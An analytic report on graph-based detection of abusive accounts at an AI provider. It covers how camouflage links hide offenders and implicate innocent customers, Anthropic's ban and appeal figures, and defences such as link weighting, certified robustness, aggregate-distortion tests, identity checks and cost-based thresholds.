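Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, found that manipulated links raised the share of guilty accounts that a detector missed from 0 to above 0.9 in many tests. Three of their four graphs contained invented offenders, and the tests measured what is possible, which may be more than most real offenders would achieve. Still, the result is a strong reason not to judge a method only by its accuracy on offenders who don't try to evade it.

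Recent surveys report that graph neural networks don't remove the problem. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan report that some fake accounts avoid connecting to each other while others connect to as many real accounts as they can, and they describe an arms race between detectors and operators. Bahi finds that heterophily, the tendency of linked nodes to differ, weakens these models in almost every field that uses them. Bahi also lists robustness, including resistance to manipulated data, among the constraints that decide whether organisations adopt them.

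A graph neural network can learn to recognise camouflage only if its training data include offenders whom the provider caught despite their camouflage. Offenders whose camouflage worked may appear in the data as harmless, and the model would then learn to treat similar accounts as harmless too.

### Which links are cheap to create or avoid?

A link is more useful to a provider if offenders cannot easily create it with strangers' accounts or avoid it between their own. The table gives rough ratings for several kinds of link, based on general reasoning because nobody appears to have published data on how hard links are to create or avoid on an AI service.

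| Kind of link | Cost of creating one with a harmless account | Cost of avoiding one between the offender's own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship or other link that needs consent | High | Low |
| Payment method | High | Medium |
| Device | High | Medium |
| Network address | Low | Low to medium |
| Timing of requests | Low | Medium |
| Similar requests | Low | High if the task requires them |

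Friendship links are rated hard to create because the other person has to agree, although the fake accounts on Renren show that enough people do. They are easy to avoid because an operator's accounts don't have to befriend each other. This combination suits methods like SybilRank, which look for a lack of links to honest users, but it is much less useful to a provider trying to use one guilty account to find others.

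Payment methods and devices are better for that purpose. An operator who wants to avoid sharing them needs separate ones for each account, so the cost rises with the size of the campaign. This may be an obstacle for someone with thousands of accounts, but hardly for someone with ten.

Network addresses are weak in both respects. Strangers often share them, and Yu and colleagues noted that attackers can easily obtain many. Yu adds that allowing only one account per address would cause serious problems for people who share an address, and still wouldn't stop an attacker who controls a block of them.

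Although similar requests are easy to imitate, they can be hard for coordinated accounts to avoid. A distiller who wants thousands of examples of one narrow skill has to keep asking for that skill, and varying the requests to look less coordinated may make the collected answers less useful. The forty letters in the tram example also have to oppose the same line, whichever accounts ask for them.

Avoiding one signal can also strengthen another. Renren's detector treated an account as suspicious if a high share of its friend requests were refused. Yang and colleagues considered how fake accounts might respond. Real users accepted only about 26% of their requests, so to reach a 50% acceptance rate, a fake account would have to send about a third of its requests to other fakes, which would always accept. In simulations, fakes that did this formed close-knit groups, which had been missing from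 Renren, and a detector that looked for such groups could find them.

A proxy reseller's accounts carry requests from many unrelated customers, so they become linked to harmless people without the reseller trying to camouflage them, and the customers pay for the service that creates those links. A provider therefore can't assume that camouflage is rare just because it would be expensive for a single offender to arrange.

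## How do links make innocent accounts look guilty?

A camouflage link lowers the offender's smoothed score and raises the score of the harmless account at its other end. The owner of that account may not know the link exists.

### An innocent account in the ring

In the worked example of smoothing, accounts A, B and C all have links to each other, and their own scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose all three are guilty. An innocent account X, with an own score of 0.1, has a link of weight 1 to each of them, perhaps because all four use the same proxy. At λ = 1, each smoothed score is now 0.4 times the account's own score plus 0.2 times each of the other three own scores:

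- A: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.50
- B and C: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.38
- X: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.34

Without X, B and C scored 0.45. With X included, they fall below the threshold of 0.4. X's score more than triples but stays under the threshold, so the harm in this case is that two offenders go undetected.

If the three guilty accounts each score 0.9 on their own, X's score reaches 0.58 and the provider flags it along with them. The table shows how X's score depends on the number of such accounts when they and X are all linked to each other.

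| Guilty accounts linked to X | X's smoothed score if its own score is 0.1 | If its own score is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

If X has two or more guilty neighbours, it crosses the threshold even when its own score is zero, so its owner can't avoid the flag by behaving well.

A lower λ could keep X from being flagged, but with three guilty neighbours it would have to be ¼ or less. In the original example without X, the provider needed a λ above ⅓ to catch B and C through their links to A. Any λ above ⅓ would also flag X.

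Links to harmless accounts would lower X's score. If X were also linked to five harmless accounts with own scores of 0.1 and no other links, its score would drop from 0.58 to 0.34, and theirs would rise to 0.22. A new customer whose first recorded links are to offenders therefore lacks the partial protection that an established customer gets from links to ordinary colleagues.

Other methods can give X a higher score. Label propagation ignores X's own score, so if X's only links are to known offenders, X gets a score of 1. In the belief propagation example, links to three otherwise unconnected accounts, each with a 0.9 probability of guilt, would raise X's probability from 0.1 to 0.72.

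### Two hundred accounts at one address

Suppose 200 accounts use the same network address and ten of them are guilty. If the provider bans everyone on the address, its precision is 5%, and 190 innocent customers lose their accounts.

The address is still useful evidence. If 0.1% of all accounts on the service are guilty, guilt is 50 times as common at this address as on the service overall. That is a good reason to look at these accounts first, but banning them all makes sense only if missing one offender is at least 19 times as bad as banning one innocent customer.

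Smoothing without a hub discount misses the guilty accounts here instead. If the guilty accounts have own scores of 0.9 and the others 0.1, and every pair has a link of weight 1, all 200 accounts end up at about 0.14. That is below the threshold of 0.4, so the provider flags none of them. Once 76 of the 200 are guilty, all of them cross the threshold together, including the 124 innocent ones.

Innocent customers also protect the offenders who share their address, even if the offenders never planned it. A provider should be less willing to ban everyone at an address as the number of honest customers there rises.

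### Stolen keys and relay accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes two ways proxy resellers create such links. First, they often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals, so strangers' requests reach Claude under the victim's name.

The victim of a stolen key is in a worse position than X. The victim's account becomes linked to the reseller's fake accounts because requests from all of them arrive through the same proxies. Its own score may also rise, since the provider counts the strangers' requests as the victim's behaviour. The two scores can then look like independent evidence of misuse, although both reflect the same theft.

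A company whose AI key is stolen may not have been careless. In the case where criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks, they had taken such keys from the systems of the target's software suppliers. If a company's normal traffic continues from its usual addresses while new traffic arrives from a proxy, theft is a likely explanation. Cancelling the key would then stop the misuse without punishing the company.

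The other way is through a relay account, such as the one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Someone created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic regards the research as dual-use, meaning it could help or harm, and doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

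Anthropic had good reason to act against the relay, which gave people covert access to Claude. But the grant application is not evidence of what the relay's other customers intended. Suppose one of those customers later opens their own account to continue the same project, and the provider recognises them. A path of two links now connects that account to the virus research. Both links are real, but they show only that two strangers bought access from the same reseller.

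Even a group that a provider selects for its suspicious connections can be mostly harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though the researchers may still have broken Anthropic's rules on where people can use Claude.

Some people end up in a fraudulent network without having chosen a reseller. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude, including the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. An engineer might ask Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, about some code in the evening and ask Claude about the same code at work. If Moonshot forwards the first request to Claude, a provider that links accounts by similar requests could connect the engineer's honest work account to Moonshot's fraudulent ones.

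### Links made to incriminate someone

Nobody in these cases meant to make the innocent party look guilty, but a person could create a link on purpose to get someone else blocked. A cryptocurrency case shows that this can work.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes payments to hide who paid whom. *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned* (Finneseth, 2022) reports that an anonymous person then used it to send small sums to more than 600 addresses, some of which belonged to celebrities and heads of cryptocurrency companies. Several financial websites were blocking anyone who had dealt with Tornado Cash, so some recipients were locked out.

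Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash 'Dust Attack'* reports that each payment was 0.01 ether, worth about $19 at the time. Linking 600 addresses to a sanctioned service therefore cost less than $12,000 before fees. One of the websites that blocked users belonged to the lending service Aave. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Aave said that it used a risk-scoring tool from TRM Labs, that the blocks were automatic, and that it had already resolved the problem.

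The tool recorded the payments correctly, but it was a mistake to treat a payment as evidence about the recipient, who had no way to refuse it. The law firm Willkie (2022) explains that the sanctions rules technically applied to these unsolicited payments, but that the Treasury later said it would not prioritise enforcement against recipients with no other connection to sanctioned activity.

Finneseth calls the episode a prank, and sending hundreds of random payments is a poor way to frame a particular person. The case is therefore good evidence that automatic rules can punish people for links that others made, but weak evidence of how often anyone seriously tries to frame others this way, and no evidence of how common the practice is on AI services. On those services, the risk is greatest for links that one party can create alone, such as similar requests or a shared network, and a provider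 shouldn't treat these as proof against anyone.

### Channels that YouTube removed by mistake

YouTube removed several established channels in November 2025 because it had linked them to a channel their owners said they didn't know. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports the case of Enderman, who makes videos about Windows. YouTube told him it had removed his second channel because of a link to a channel with at least three copyright strikes. That channel had a Japanese name, and Enderman said he had nothing to do with it. His main channel, with more than 350,000 subscribers, disappeared soon afterwards.

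Suspicion had first spread over an apparently false link from the Japanese channel to Enderman's second channel. It then spread over a correct link between his own two channels, so the error reached the channel that mattered most to him.

SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* describes another channel, Scrachit Gaming, which had about 402,000 subscribers when YouTube removed it for an alleged link to the same Japanese channel. YouTube restored Scrachit Gaming on the day its owner complained on X, and Enderman also got his channels back. SlashGear notes that outsiders can't tell how YouTube decides that two channels belong together, or whether a person checked the decision.

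PiunikaWeb attributes the removals to a glitch, but YouTube said on 13 November that its systems had no bugs or known issues, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. YouTube said it uses both automation and people to find related channels. It also said it had reviewed hundreds of social media posts about terminations, upheld the vast majority of the decisions and overturned only a handful. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube acknowledged that those few decisions were wrong.

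Even if YouTube is right, we can't work out an error rate for links from a handful of reversals. The complaints concerned all kinds of terminations, including many for spam, and came from people who had made their case in public. A creator with 400,000 subscribers can get YouTube's attention within a day, but one with 40 probably can't.

### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals since the second half of 2024.

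| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold. Appeals grew at about the same rate, but the share that succeeded tripled. More of the bans may have been wrong, Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse its decisions, or a different mix of customers may have appealed.

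None of these numbers is a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless accounts that a provider flags. Calculating it would require knowing how many harmless accounts Anthropic has and how many of those it banned, and the figures include neither.

These figures don't even show what share of the bans was wrong. If Anthropic reversed only mistaken bans, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4% of all the accounts it banned. If customers who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, and every appeal had the right outcome, the number would be about 1.2 million, or 10.6%. The true number may well be between these two, since people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal for each one. But it could be higher if Anthropic rejected many valid appeals.

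The figures also don't show how many bans relied on links. For 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for a ban. From the second half of 2025, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The periods may not be fully comparable, and a customer who connects from an unsupported country is counted in the same total as a member of a fraud network. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't published a full breakdown of the reasons.

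Links would also make the totals harder to interpret, because one decision about a shared card can produce 5,000 bans. The 42,000 reversals could come from 42,000 separate mistakes, or from a few bad links that each got a large group of accounts banned.

### Should people answer for their links?

The usual objection to guilt by association is that people should answer only for their own conduct. That objection clearly applies to account X, because the provider flags it if it has two or more guilty neighbours, whatever its owner does.

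However, a link can be evidence that the same person is behind both accounts. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* bars people whose channels it has terminated from using, owning or creating any others. YouTube can't enforce that rule without connecting a person's old channel to their new one.

How much this reply justifies depends on the link. In the earlier example of likelihood ratios, an account that shared a proven offender's payment card had about a 75% chance of being guilty, compared with 0.6% for one that shared only a cloud address. If the provider banned every account that shared the card, it would ban about one innocent customer for every three offenders, whereas banning every account that shared only the address would ban more than 160 innocent customers for each offender.

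The 75% is a statistic about people who share cards, but a monitor that reads an account's own requests also relies on statistics about other people, because it has learned which requests offenders tend to send. Rejecting the 75% because it isn't specific to this customer would also rule out nearly all automated detection.

A better objection is that customers can explain or rewrite requests that look suspicious, but can't do the same about an address they share with a stranger. They may not know that the stranger exists. Students in halls of residence and families with one payment card are also more likely to have an accidental link to an offender, because they share more items than people who live alone and pay for everything themselves.

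### Reasons and appeals

A customer can dispute a link only after learning about it. YouTube's notice named the Japanese channel, so Enderman could answer the actual accusation.

Some of Anthropic's customers say they received much less information. In the 新智元 article, a developer with a paid subscription says Anthropic rejected an appeal and referred only generally to its usage policies. In an anonymous forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company reports that about 70 colleagues lost their Claude accounts at once. The email seemed to be about the employee personally, so they searched their recent activity for a cause before learning that the whole organisation had lost access. Neither report is verified. If the second is accurate, a message that mentioned the organisation would have spared the employee that search.

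Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content must give specific reasons when it closes an account because that content is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and the platforms can't leave the outcome of a complaint to software alone.

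The Act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). One likely reason is that the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat with a model doesn't do. It is also unclear whether Article 17 applies to a ban based only on a link, since the company would be objecting to the customer's connections and not to their content.

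The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may fill part of this gap. Article 22 restricts purely automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the person can still ask for a human review and contest the result. Losing a casual chat account may not be significant enough to qualify, but a freelance programmer who loses their main tool has a stronger case. A company has no case because the law protects only individuals.

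Giving reasons also has a drawback for the provider. If the provider tells a customer that their account shares a payment card with a banned one, an innocent person can explain that the card belongs to a relative, but an offender learns which detail exposed them.

### How people change their ties when ties count

People who know that their connections affect their scores have a reason to choose those connections differently. Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, using a mathematical model of lenders who judge borrowers partly by their friends.

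In the model, people prefer friends whose creditworthiness is similar to their own, and a friendship forms only if both sides agree. The lender sees a noisy signal of each person's creditworthiness. The precision of the signals is c, so a larger c means smaller errors. If y is the list of signals and L the graph Laplacian, the lender's best estimates are

(I + L/c)⁻¹y.

This is the smoothing formula with λ = 1/c. Smoothing therefore gives the best possible estimate if links form the way the model assumes, and it should be stronger when the accounts' own scores are less reliable.

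That result assumes that people choose friends without thinking about their scores. People who do think about their scores become less willing to befriend anyone less creditworthy than themselves. They end up with fewer friends, but those friends are more like them, so the lender learns more from each friendship.

Write φ for how selective people are, with φ = 1 if they ignore their scores. The average number of friends is proportional to 1/√φ, and each friend adds cφ/(c + φ) to the precision of the lender's estimate. For example, φ = 4 would reduce an average of ten friends to five:

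| | Precise signals (c = 4) | Imprecise signals (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the estimate with ten friends (φ = 1) | 4 + 10 × 0.8 = 12 | 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 |
| With five friends (φ = 4) | 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 | 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 |

The estimates improve only if c is greater than √φ. Providers whose own scores are weak need links the most, but theirs are the estimates that get worse when people adapt.

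In a second version of the model, people are either good or bad credit risks. The bad risks start to avoid each other, because each friendship between them makes the lender more suspicious. Wei and colleagues warn that this kind of scoring could lead to discrimination against people who are already financially disadvantaged.

Wei and colleagues derived these results from a model and didn't test them on real borrowers. Their model also assumes that ties require mutual consent. They point out that without this requirement, anyone could link to a creditworthy person to raise their own score, and ties would no longer mean anything. Many links between AI accounts need no consent, so the model's more optimistic result, that adaptation can make scores more accurate, may not apply to them.

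Honest customers might still change their behavior if they learned that shared items count against them. They might stop working from the library or sharing a card with their family. Each change would slightly inconvenience someone who has done nothing wrong, and it would also remove links to harmless accounts. Five such links kept X below the threshold, so customers who cut theirs would be more likely to cross it the next time an accidental link connected them to an offender.

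## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

At least five repairs address the ways links can hide guilty accounts or incriminate innocent ones. Researchers have tested most of these repairs on fixed records of past fraud, where the offenders had no chance to respond to the new detector.

### Trust links by what they cost to fake

The simplest defence against camouflage is to give little weight to links that an offender can easily create with a stranger's account. Suppose the three guilty accounts in the camouflage example share a card, and each also has two camouflage links through a network address. When every link has a weight of 1, the smoothed scores are 0.33, 0.21 and 0.21, all below the threshold of 0.4. Lowering the weight of address links to 0.05 raises the scores to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.41, so the provider flags all three accounts.

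The offender can undo this by adding a third address link to each account, which brings the two weaker scores down to 0.39. A lower weight per link therefore only raises the number of links an offender needs. The absolute penalty has the same weakness because it limits the effect of each link separately.

Capping the total weight of an account's address links at 0.1 keeps the three scores above 0.4, however many harmless accounts use the same address. The cap also protects innocent customers. Account X had an own score of 0.1 but ended at 0.58 because of its links to three guilty accounts. If those links ran through an address, it would end at 0.17 with the cap.

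However, the cap also weakens true evidence. If the three guilty accounts shared only an address, the two weaker ones would end at 0.33 instead of 0.45, and the provider would miss them. The provider also has to judge which links are easy to fake, and a thief with a stolen card can create a link to a stranger even if that type of link is usually hard to fake.

The provider can also limit how much it infers from a few labelled neighbours. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-Gate*, estimate the risk around an account as

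(guilty labelled neighbours + κπ) ÷ (all labelled neighbours + κ),

where π is the share of guilty accounts in the training data and κ sets how much evidence it takes to move away from that share. With π at 1% and κ at 12, an account whose only labelled neighbour is guilty gets an estimate of 9% instead of 100%. Ten guilty neighbours out of ten give 46%. Adding ten neighbours labelled harmless lowers that to 32%, so the formula limits the effect of a single link but doesn't stop camouflage.

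*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) has the closest published measurement of how much accuracy is lost by weakening links. It studied a classifier that spreads its predictions by a random walk with restarts. Lowering the probability that the walk follows a link meant that manipulated links changed far fewer predictions, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5%. The paper recommends setting this probability as low as accuracy allows. Its main tests used networks of scientific papers with no deliberate camouflage, so accuracy could fall further on an account graph.

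### Learn which neighbours to ignore

Fixed weights treat all links of one kind alike. A model can instead learn which neighbours to use.

An early example is CARE-GNN, which Dou, Liu and colleagues built to detect fake reviews (*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, 2020). It first predicts each node's label from the node's own features. For each kind of link, it then keeps only the neighbours whose predictions are closest to the node's own and averages over them. The share it keeps goes up or down by 0.02 after each round of training, depending on whether the chosen neighbours have become more similar.

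CARE-GNN reached an AUROC of 0.76 on a set of Yelp reviews, compared with 0.62 for the best competitor. On Amazon reviewers, it reached 0.90, compared with 0.86. But on Amazon, the part of the model that used only a node's own features did about as well as the whole model, so the neighbours added little.

Dou and colleagues treat the low similarity of linked nodes as evidence of camouflage. Only 5% of the reviews linked to a fake Yelp review by the same product and star rating were also fake, compared with 14.5% of all reviews. This is weak evidence of intent, because anyone who gives a popular restaurant five stars is linked to hundreds of honest reviewers, whether or not they want to be.

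CARE-GNN discards neighbours that differ from the node being scored, but these can also be informative. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces GAGA, a model that sorts each node's neighbours into known frauds, known honest nodes and unknown ones. GAGA averages the features of each group separately and learns how much weight to give each average. Honest neighbours then provide a contrast instead of diluting the evidence from fraudulent ones. The table gives average precision in the paper's tests.

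| Method | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph network | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Best other competitor | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| GAGA | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Label propagation, which assumes that linked items tend to be alike (homophily), scored only 0.26 on the Yelp reviews. GAGA's score fell from 0.80 to 0.70 when Wang and colleagues removed both the grouping and the markers that identify each average's group, distance and kind of link, so the grouping may explain only part of the drop. They also tested GAGA on 13 million websites from the Chinese search company Baidu, where it scored 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the best competitor and 0.51 for a model without links.

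These gains depend on having many labels. GAGA scored 0.80 on Yelp when trained with labels for 40% of the reviews, 0.59 with 10% and 0.31 with 1%. An AI service probably has reliable labels for far less than 1% of its accounts. GAGA also gave the most weight to links between reviews by the same user, which had the same label about 91% of the time. Having those links is like already knowing that one operator runs two accounts, which a provider usually has to find out.

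Results from 2026 raise the question of whether neighbours' labels are needed. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each node's features, its neighbours' average features and the differences between the two. They trained a second model that also used the labels of neighbours in the training data. They used separate validation data to choose one of the models or a mixture of both.

| Dataset | Average precision | Lead over best outside competitor | Did validation favour neighbours' labels? |
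|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviewers | 0.91 | 0.04 | No, in all five splits |
| Yelp reviews | 0.81 | 0.08 | No, in all five splits |
| TFinance | 0.89 | 0.02 | Yes, in all five splits |

On Yelp, the model without neighbours' labels did about as well as GAGA with them, though the two papers split the data differently. A provider using any model can keep a version without label-based evidence and add that evidence only if it improves results on held-out cases.

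General-purpose graph networks designed for heterophily have done less well. *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares several as baselines on ten datasets. The best had a mean average precision of 0.32, compared with 0.31 for the best standard network. Two others scored below three of the four standard networks. Bahi observes that designs that top public leaderboards seldom reach deployment.

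Other detectors delete links between unlike nodes. *CAMERA* (2026) points out that these methods need labels, and that versions without labels must guess them first. If a detector guesses that a camouflaged account is harmless, it may keep the account's links to harmless neighbours and delete its link to the guilty one.

None of these tests let offenders respond to the detector. The Yelp and Amazon offenders may have been hiding from the systems those companies used at the time, but not from CARE-GNN or GAGA. An operator whose accounts send ordinary-looking requests might defeat a similarity filter without trying. In the tram example, all ten accounts resemble honest residents, so the filter would keep honest residents as their neighbours.

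### Prove that a few changed links can't matter

A certificate is a proof that no set of changes within a stated limit can move an account's score across the threshold, so it covers attacks within that limit that nobody has thought of yet.

The idea can be worked out by hand for account A, which has an own score of 0.9 and shares a card with accounts B and C, whose own scores are 0.3. Suppose the offender can't alter the card links but can add address links to A, each with a weight of 0.2. The worst possible new neighbour has a score of 0, because smoothing never takes a score below the lowest own score in the group. At λ = 1, A's score after k new links is therefore at least

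1.2 ÷ (2 + 0.2k).

Four new links leave A's score at 0.43 or more, but a fifth could bring it down to the threshold of 0.4, so the provider can certify A against up to four. If the offender can also add links to B and C, the guarantee covers only two links per account.

Bojchevski and Günnemann turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for classifiers that use random walks, including label propagation. The user marks some links as fixed and others as fragile, meaning that an attacker could add or remove them. The user also limits how many links can change at each node and, if desired, in the whole graph. With only the per-node limit, the algorithm finds the exact worst case, within seconds even for 10,000 fragile links. Adding the overall limit makes the exact problem intractable, so the algorithm calculates a cautious bound, and some nodes that fail the test may be safe.

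In that study, predictions were much easier to protect against removed links than against added ones. This is a problem for providers because camouflage consists of added links. Nodes whose neighbours shared their label were the most robust, but a camouflaged account is linked to accounts with a different label. Label propagation was less robust than a model that also used the nodes' own features.

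These certificates assume the attacker acts only after the model is trained. But an offender may have spent months adding links to accounts that later become training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers an attacker who knows the whole training graph and can change a limited number of its links, nodes and features.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, get their guarantee by dividing the training links among many models, so that each link reaches only one model, and having the models vote on each node. If 400 of 500 models classify an account as guilty and 100 classify it as harmless, an attacker would have to change at least 150 votes to alter the outcome. Each added or removed link can affect at most one vote, so the attacker would need to add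 or remove at least 150 links.

Dividing the links among the models leaves each with very few. On one network of scientific papers, splitting the links into more than about 50 parts left almost no connections in each part. Gosch and colleagues therefore let each model fill in likely links between nodes that seem to have the same label. This raised accuracy to about 70 to 80% in most of their tests, but it relies on homophily, which camouflage reduces. Filling in links also takes too much computation on large graphs, so the method isn't ready for a service with millions of accounts.

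A certificate against changed links is useful only if it guarantees better accuracy than a model that ignores links, since changed links can't affect that model. According to Gosch and colleagues, the guarantees against changed links in the 2025 paper fall below this baseline. A provider should apply the same test by comparing certified smoothed scores with scores calculated for each account without its links.

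The limit on changes is the hardest part to justify on an AI service. Gosch and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the nodes' features, but an offender chooses what each account requests. Their limit also counts each link separately, but a single login through a popular proxy can link an account to thousands of others, so the provider would do better to count shared items instead. Even then, a certificate only shows that a decision is stable, so an account wrongly judged harmless can have one too.

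### Test the group's effect before naming accounts

Weighting, filtering and certifying links don't help if an operator's accounts have no links and each account scores low on its own. A provider can instead look for the combined effect of many accounts, then identify which accounts contributed to it.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) does this for product ratings in two stages. The first stage doesn't use account names. It measures how far the ratings in a block of reviews differ from the product's usual ratings. It then subtracts the difference that chance would produce, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up over time and raise suspicion.

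The second stage gives every account in a block the same evidence, positive or negative, and adds up each account's evidence over all its blocks. An honest customer may review one manipulated product by coincidence, but an account that keeps appearing in distorted blocks builds up a high score, even if each of its ratings looks normal. Links to harmless accounts don't lower that score, because scores don't pass along links.

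Guo and colleagues tested this on real Amazon review histories by changing six of the 30 ratings in selected blocks to five stars and assigning them to invented accounts. Each invented account appeared in eight blocks and had a matching clean account with the same activity in the unaltered blocks, so the two could not be distinguished by counting reviews. The evidence score separated the invented accounts from their clean matches with an AUROC of 0.74.

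The distortion score works best when combined with evidence from links. In a further test, some invented accounts distorted ratings, while others didn't but repeatedly reviewed the same products as their teammates. On this mixture, the distortion score reached 0.62 and a score for repeated joint activity reached 0.75. Putting the two on the same scale and adding them gave 0.87.

The method fails if the accounts are disposable, because an account used once is scored on evidence from only one block. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude such campaigns. The method can also fail when manipulation moves a product's recent ratings closer to its history. In one test where changing three ratings per block had this effect, the AUROC fell to 0.18, meaning the guilty accounts usually looked less suspicious than their twins.

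The twin test is also easier than detection in practice. When Guo and colleagues used the score to rank the invented accounts among about 1.7 million real ones, an investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones. Ranking by number of reviews would have required inspecting only 907, because few real customers had reviewed as many as eight of the products. Guo and colleagues intend the score for ranking accounts for investigation, and they say a separate evaluation is needed for campaigns that choose their targets in response to the detector.

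An AI service has no product ratings, so it would need a different measure of distortion. It could check whether the mix of topics in requests from one region, or the share of traffic aimed at a narrow skill, differs from its usual level. Forty letters about one tram line in an evening would stand out in a small town, but so would the letters of ten real residents writing before the deadline.

### Ask who is behind the account

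An identity check is useful when links make an account suspicious but can't show whether its owner is guilty. It gives an innocent customer a way to respond to a link they can't explain. It also makes large networks more expensive, because an operator with 1,000 accounts may need 1,000 sets of documents.

Anthropic says its systems can require an identity check when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says customers must provide a physical, government-issued identity document. The process, which may include a selfie, usually takes less than five minutes, and customers can try more than once. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them, for example when it reviews an appeal.

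The same identity document on two accounts would be excellent evidence of common control. Anthropic says it uses this data only to confirm who a person is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, so it is unclear whether the company compares documents across accounts.

An identity check can't establish what a person intends to do. An operator can pay people to verify accounts or use stolen documents. Anthropic describes a banned operator who soon returned under new identities, which suggests that determined offenders can obtain them. The check also provides little information about a proxy reseller's customers, because the person who passes it may not be the one sending the requests.

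The check itself seems to have led to bans for some customers. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic said that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that its team had confirmed them. Anthropic did not name the violation in the letter.

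Meduza notes that Anthropic's policy restricts where people use Claude and doesn't mention citizenship. Some users with Chinese passports said they had passed the check. Anthropic had not commented, and these reports are unverified and come from people who may have broken other rules, so they don't show that a passport alone caused any ban. If the check does treat nationality as evidence of location, it will wrongly exclude people who have moved abroad.

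### Match the response to the probability of guilt

A provider can respond to a suspicious account with measures short of a ban, and it can set a separate threshold for each response based on how much that response would harm an innocent user.

Let p be the probability that an account is guilty, W the cost of acting against an innocent customer and M the cost of leaving a guilty account alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when

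p > W ÷ (W + M).

Suppose a miss costs 1, a wrongful ban costs 9 and an unnecessary identity check costs 0.25. The provider should then ban above 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 and check above 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. For an account with a 0.34 probability of guilt, the expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.34 × 1 = 0.34 |
| Identity check | 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.17 |
| Ban | 0.66 × 9 = 5.94 |

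The provider should check this account, not ban it. The thresholds also depend on the kind of misuse. If the account may be helping with a serious attack, and a miss is therefore given a weight of 9 instead of 1, the threshold for a ban drops to 0.5.

The figure of 0.25 assumes that all innocent customers pass the check. If 5% of them fail and lose their accounts, the average cost of checking an innocent customer rises to 0.25 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.70. The threshold for a check is then 0.41, so the provider should leave the account at 0.34 alone. The complaints about Russian passports therefore matter even if we consider only the provider's total costs. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many innocent customers fail.

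The rule also assumes that each response stops every guilty account. If innocent customers always pass the check but it stops only half of the offenders, checking is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above 0.33, instead of 0.2. Above 0.95, banning immediately becomes better than checking. If the check stopped all offenders, there would be no reason to ban anyone before they failed it.

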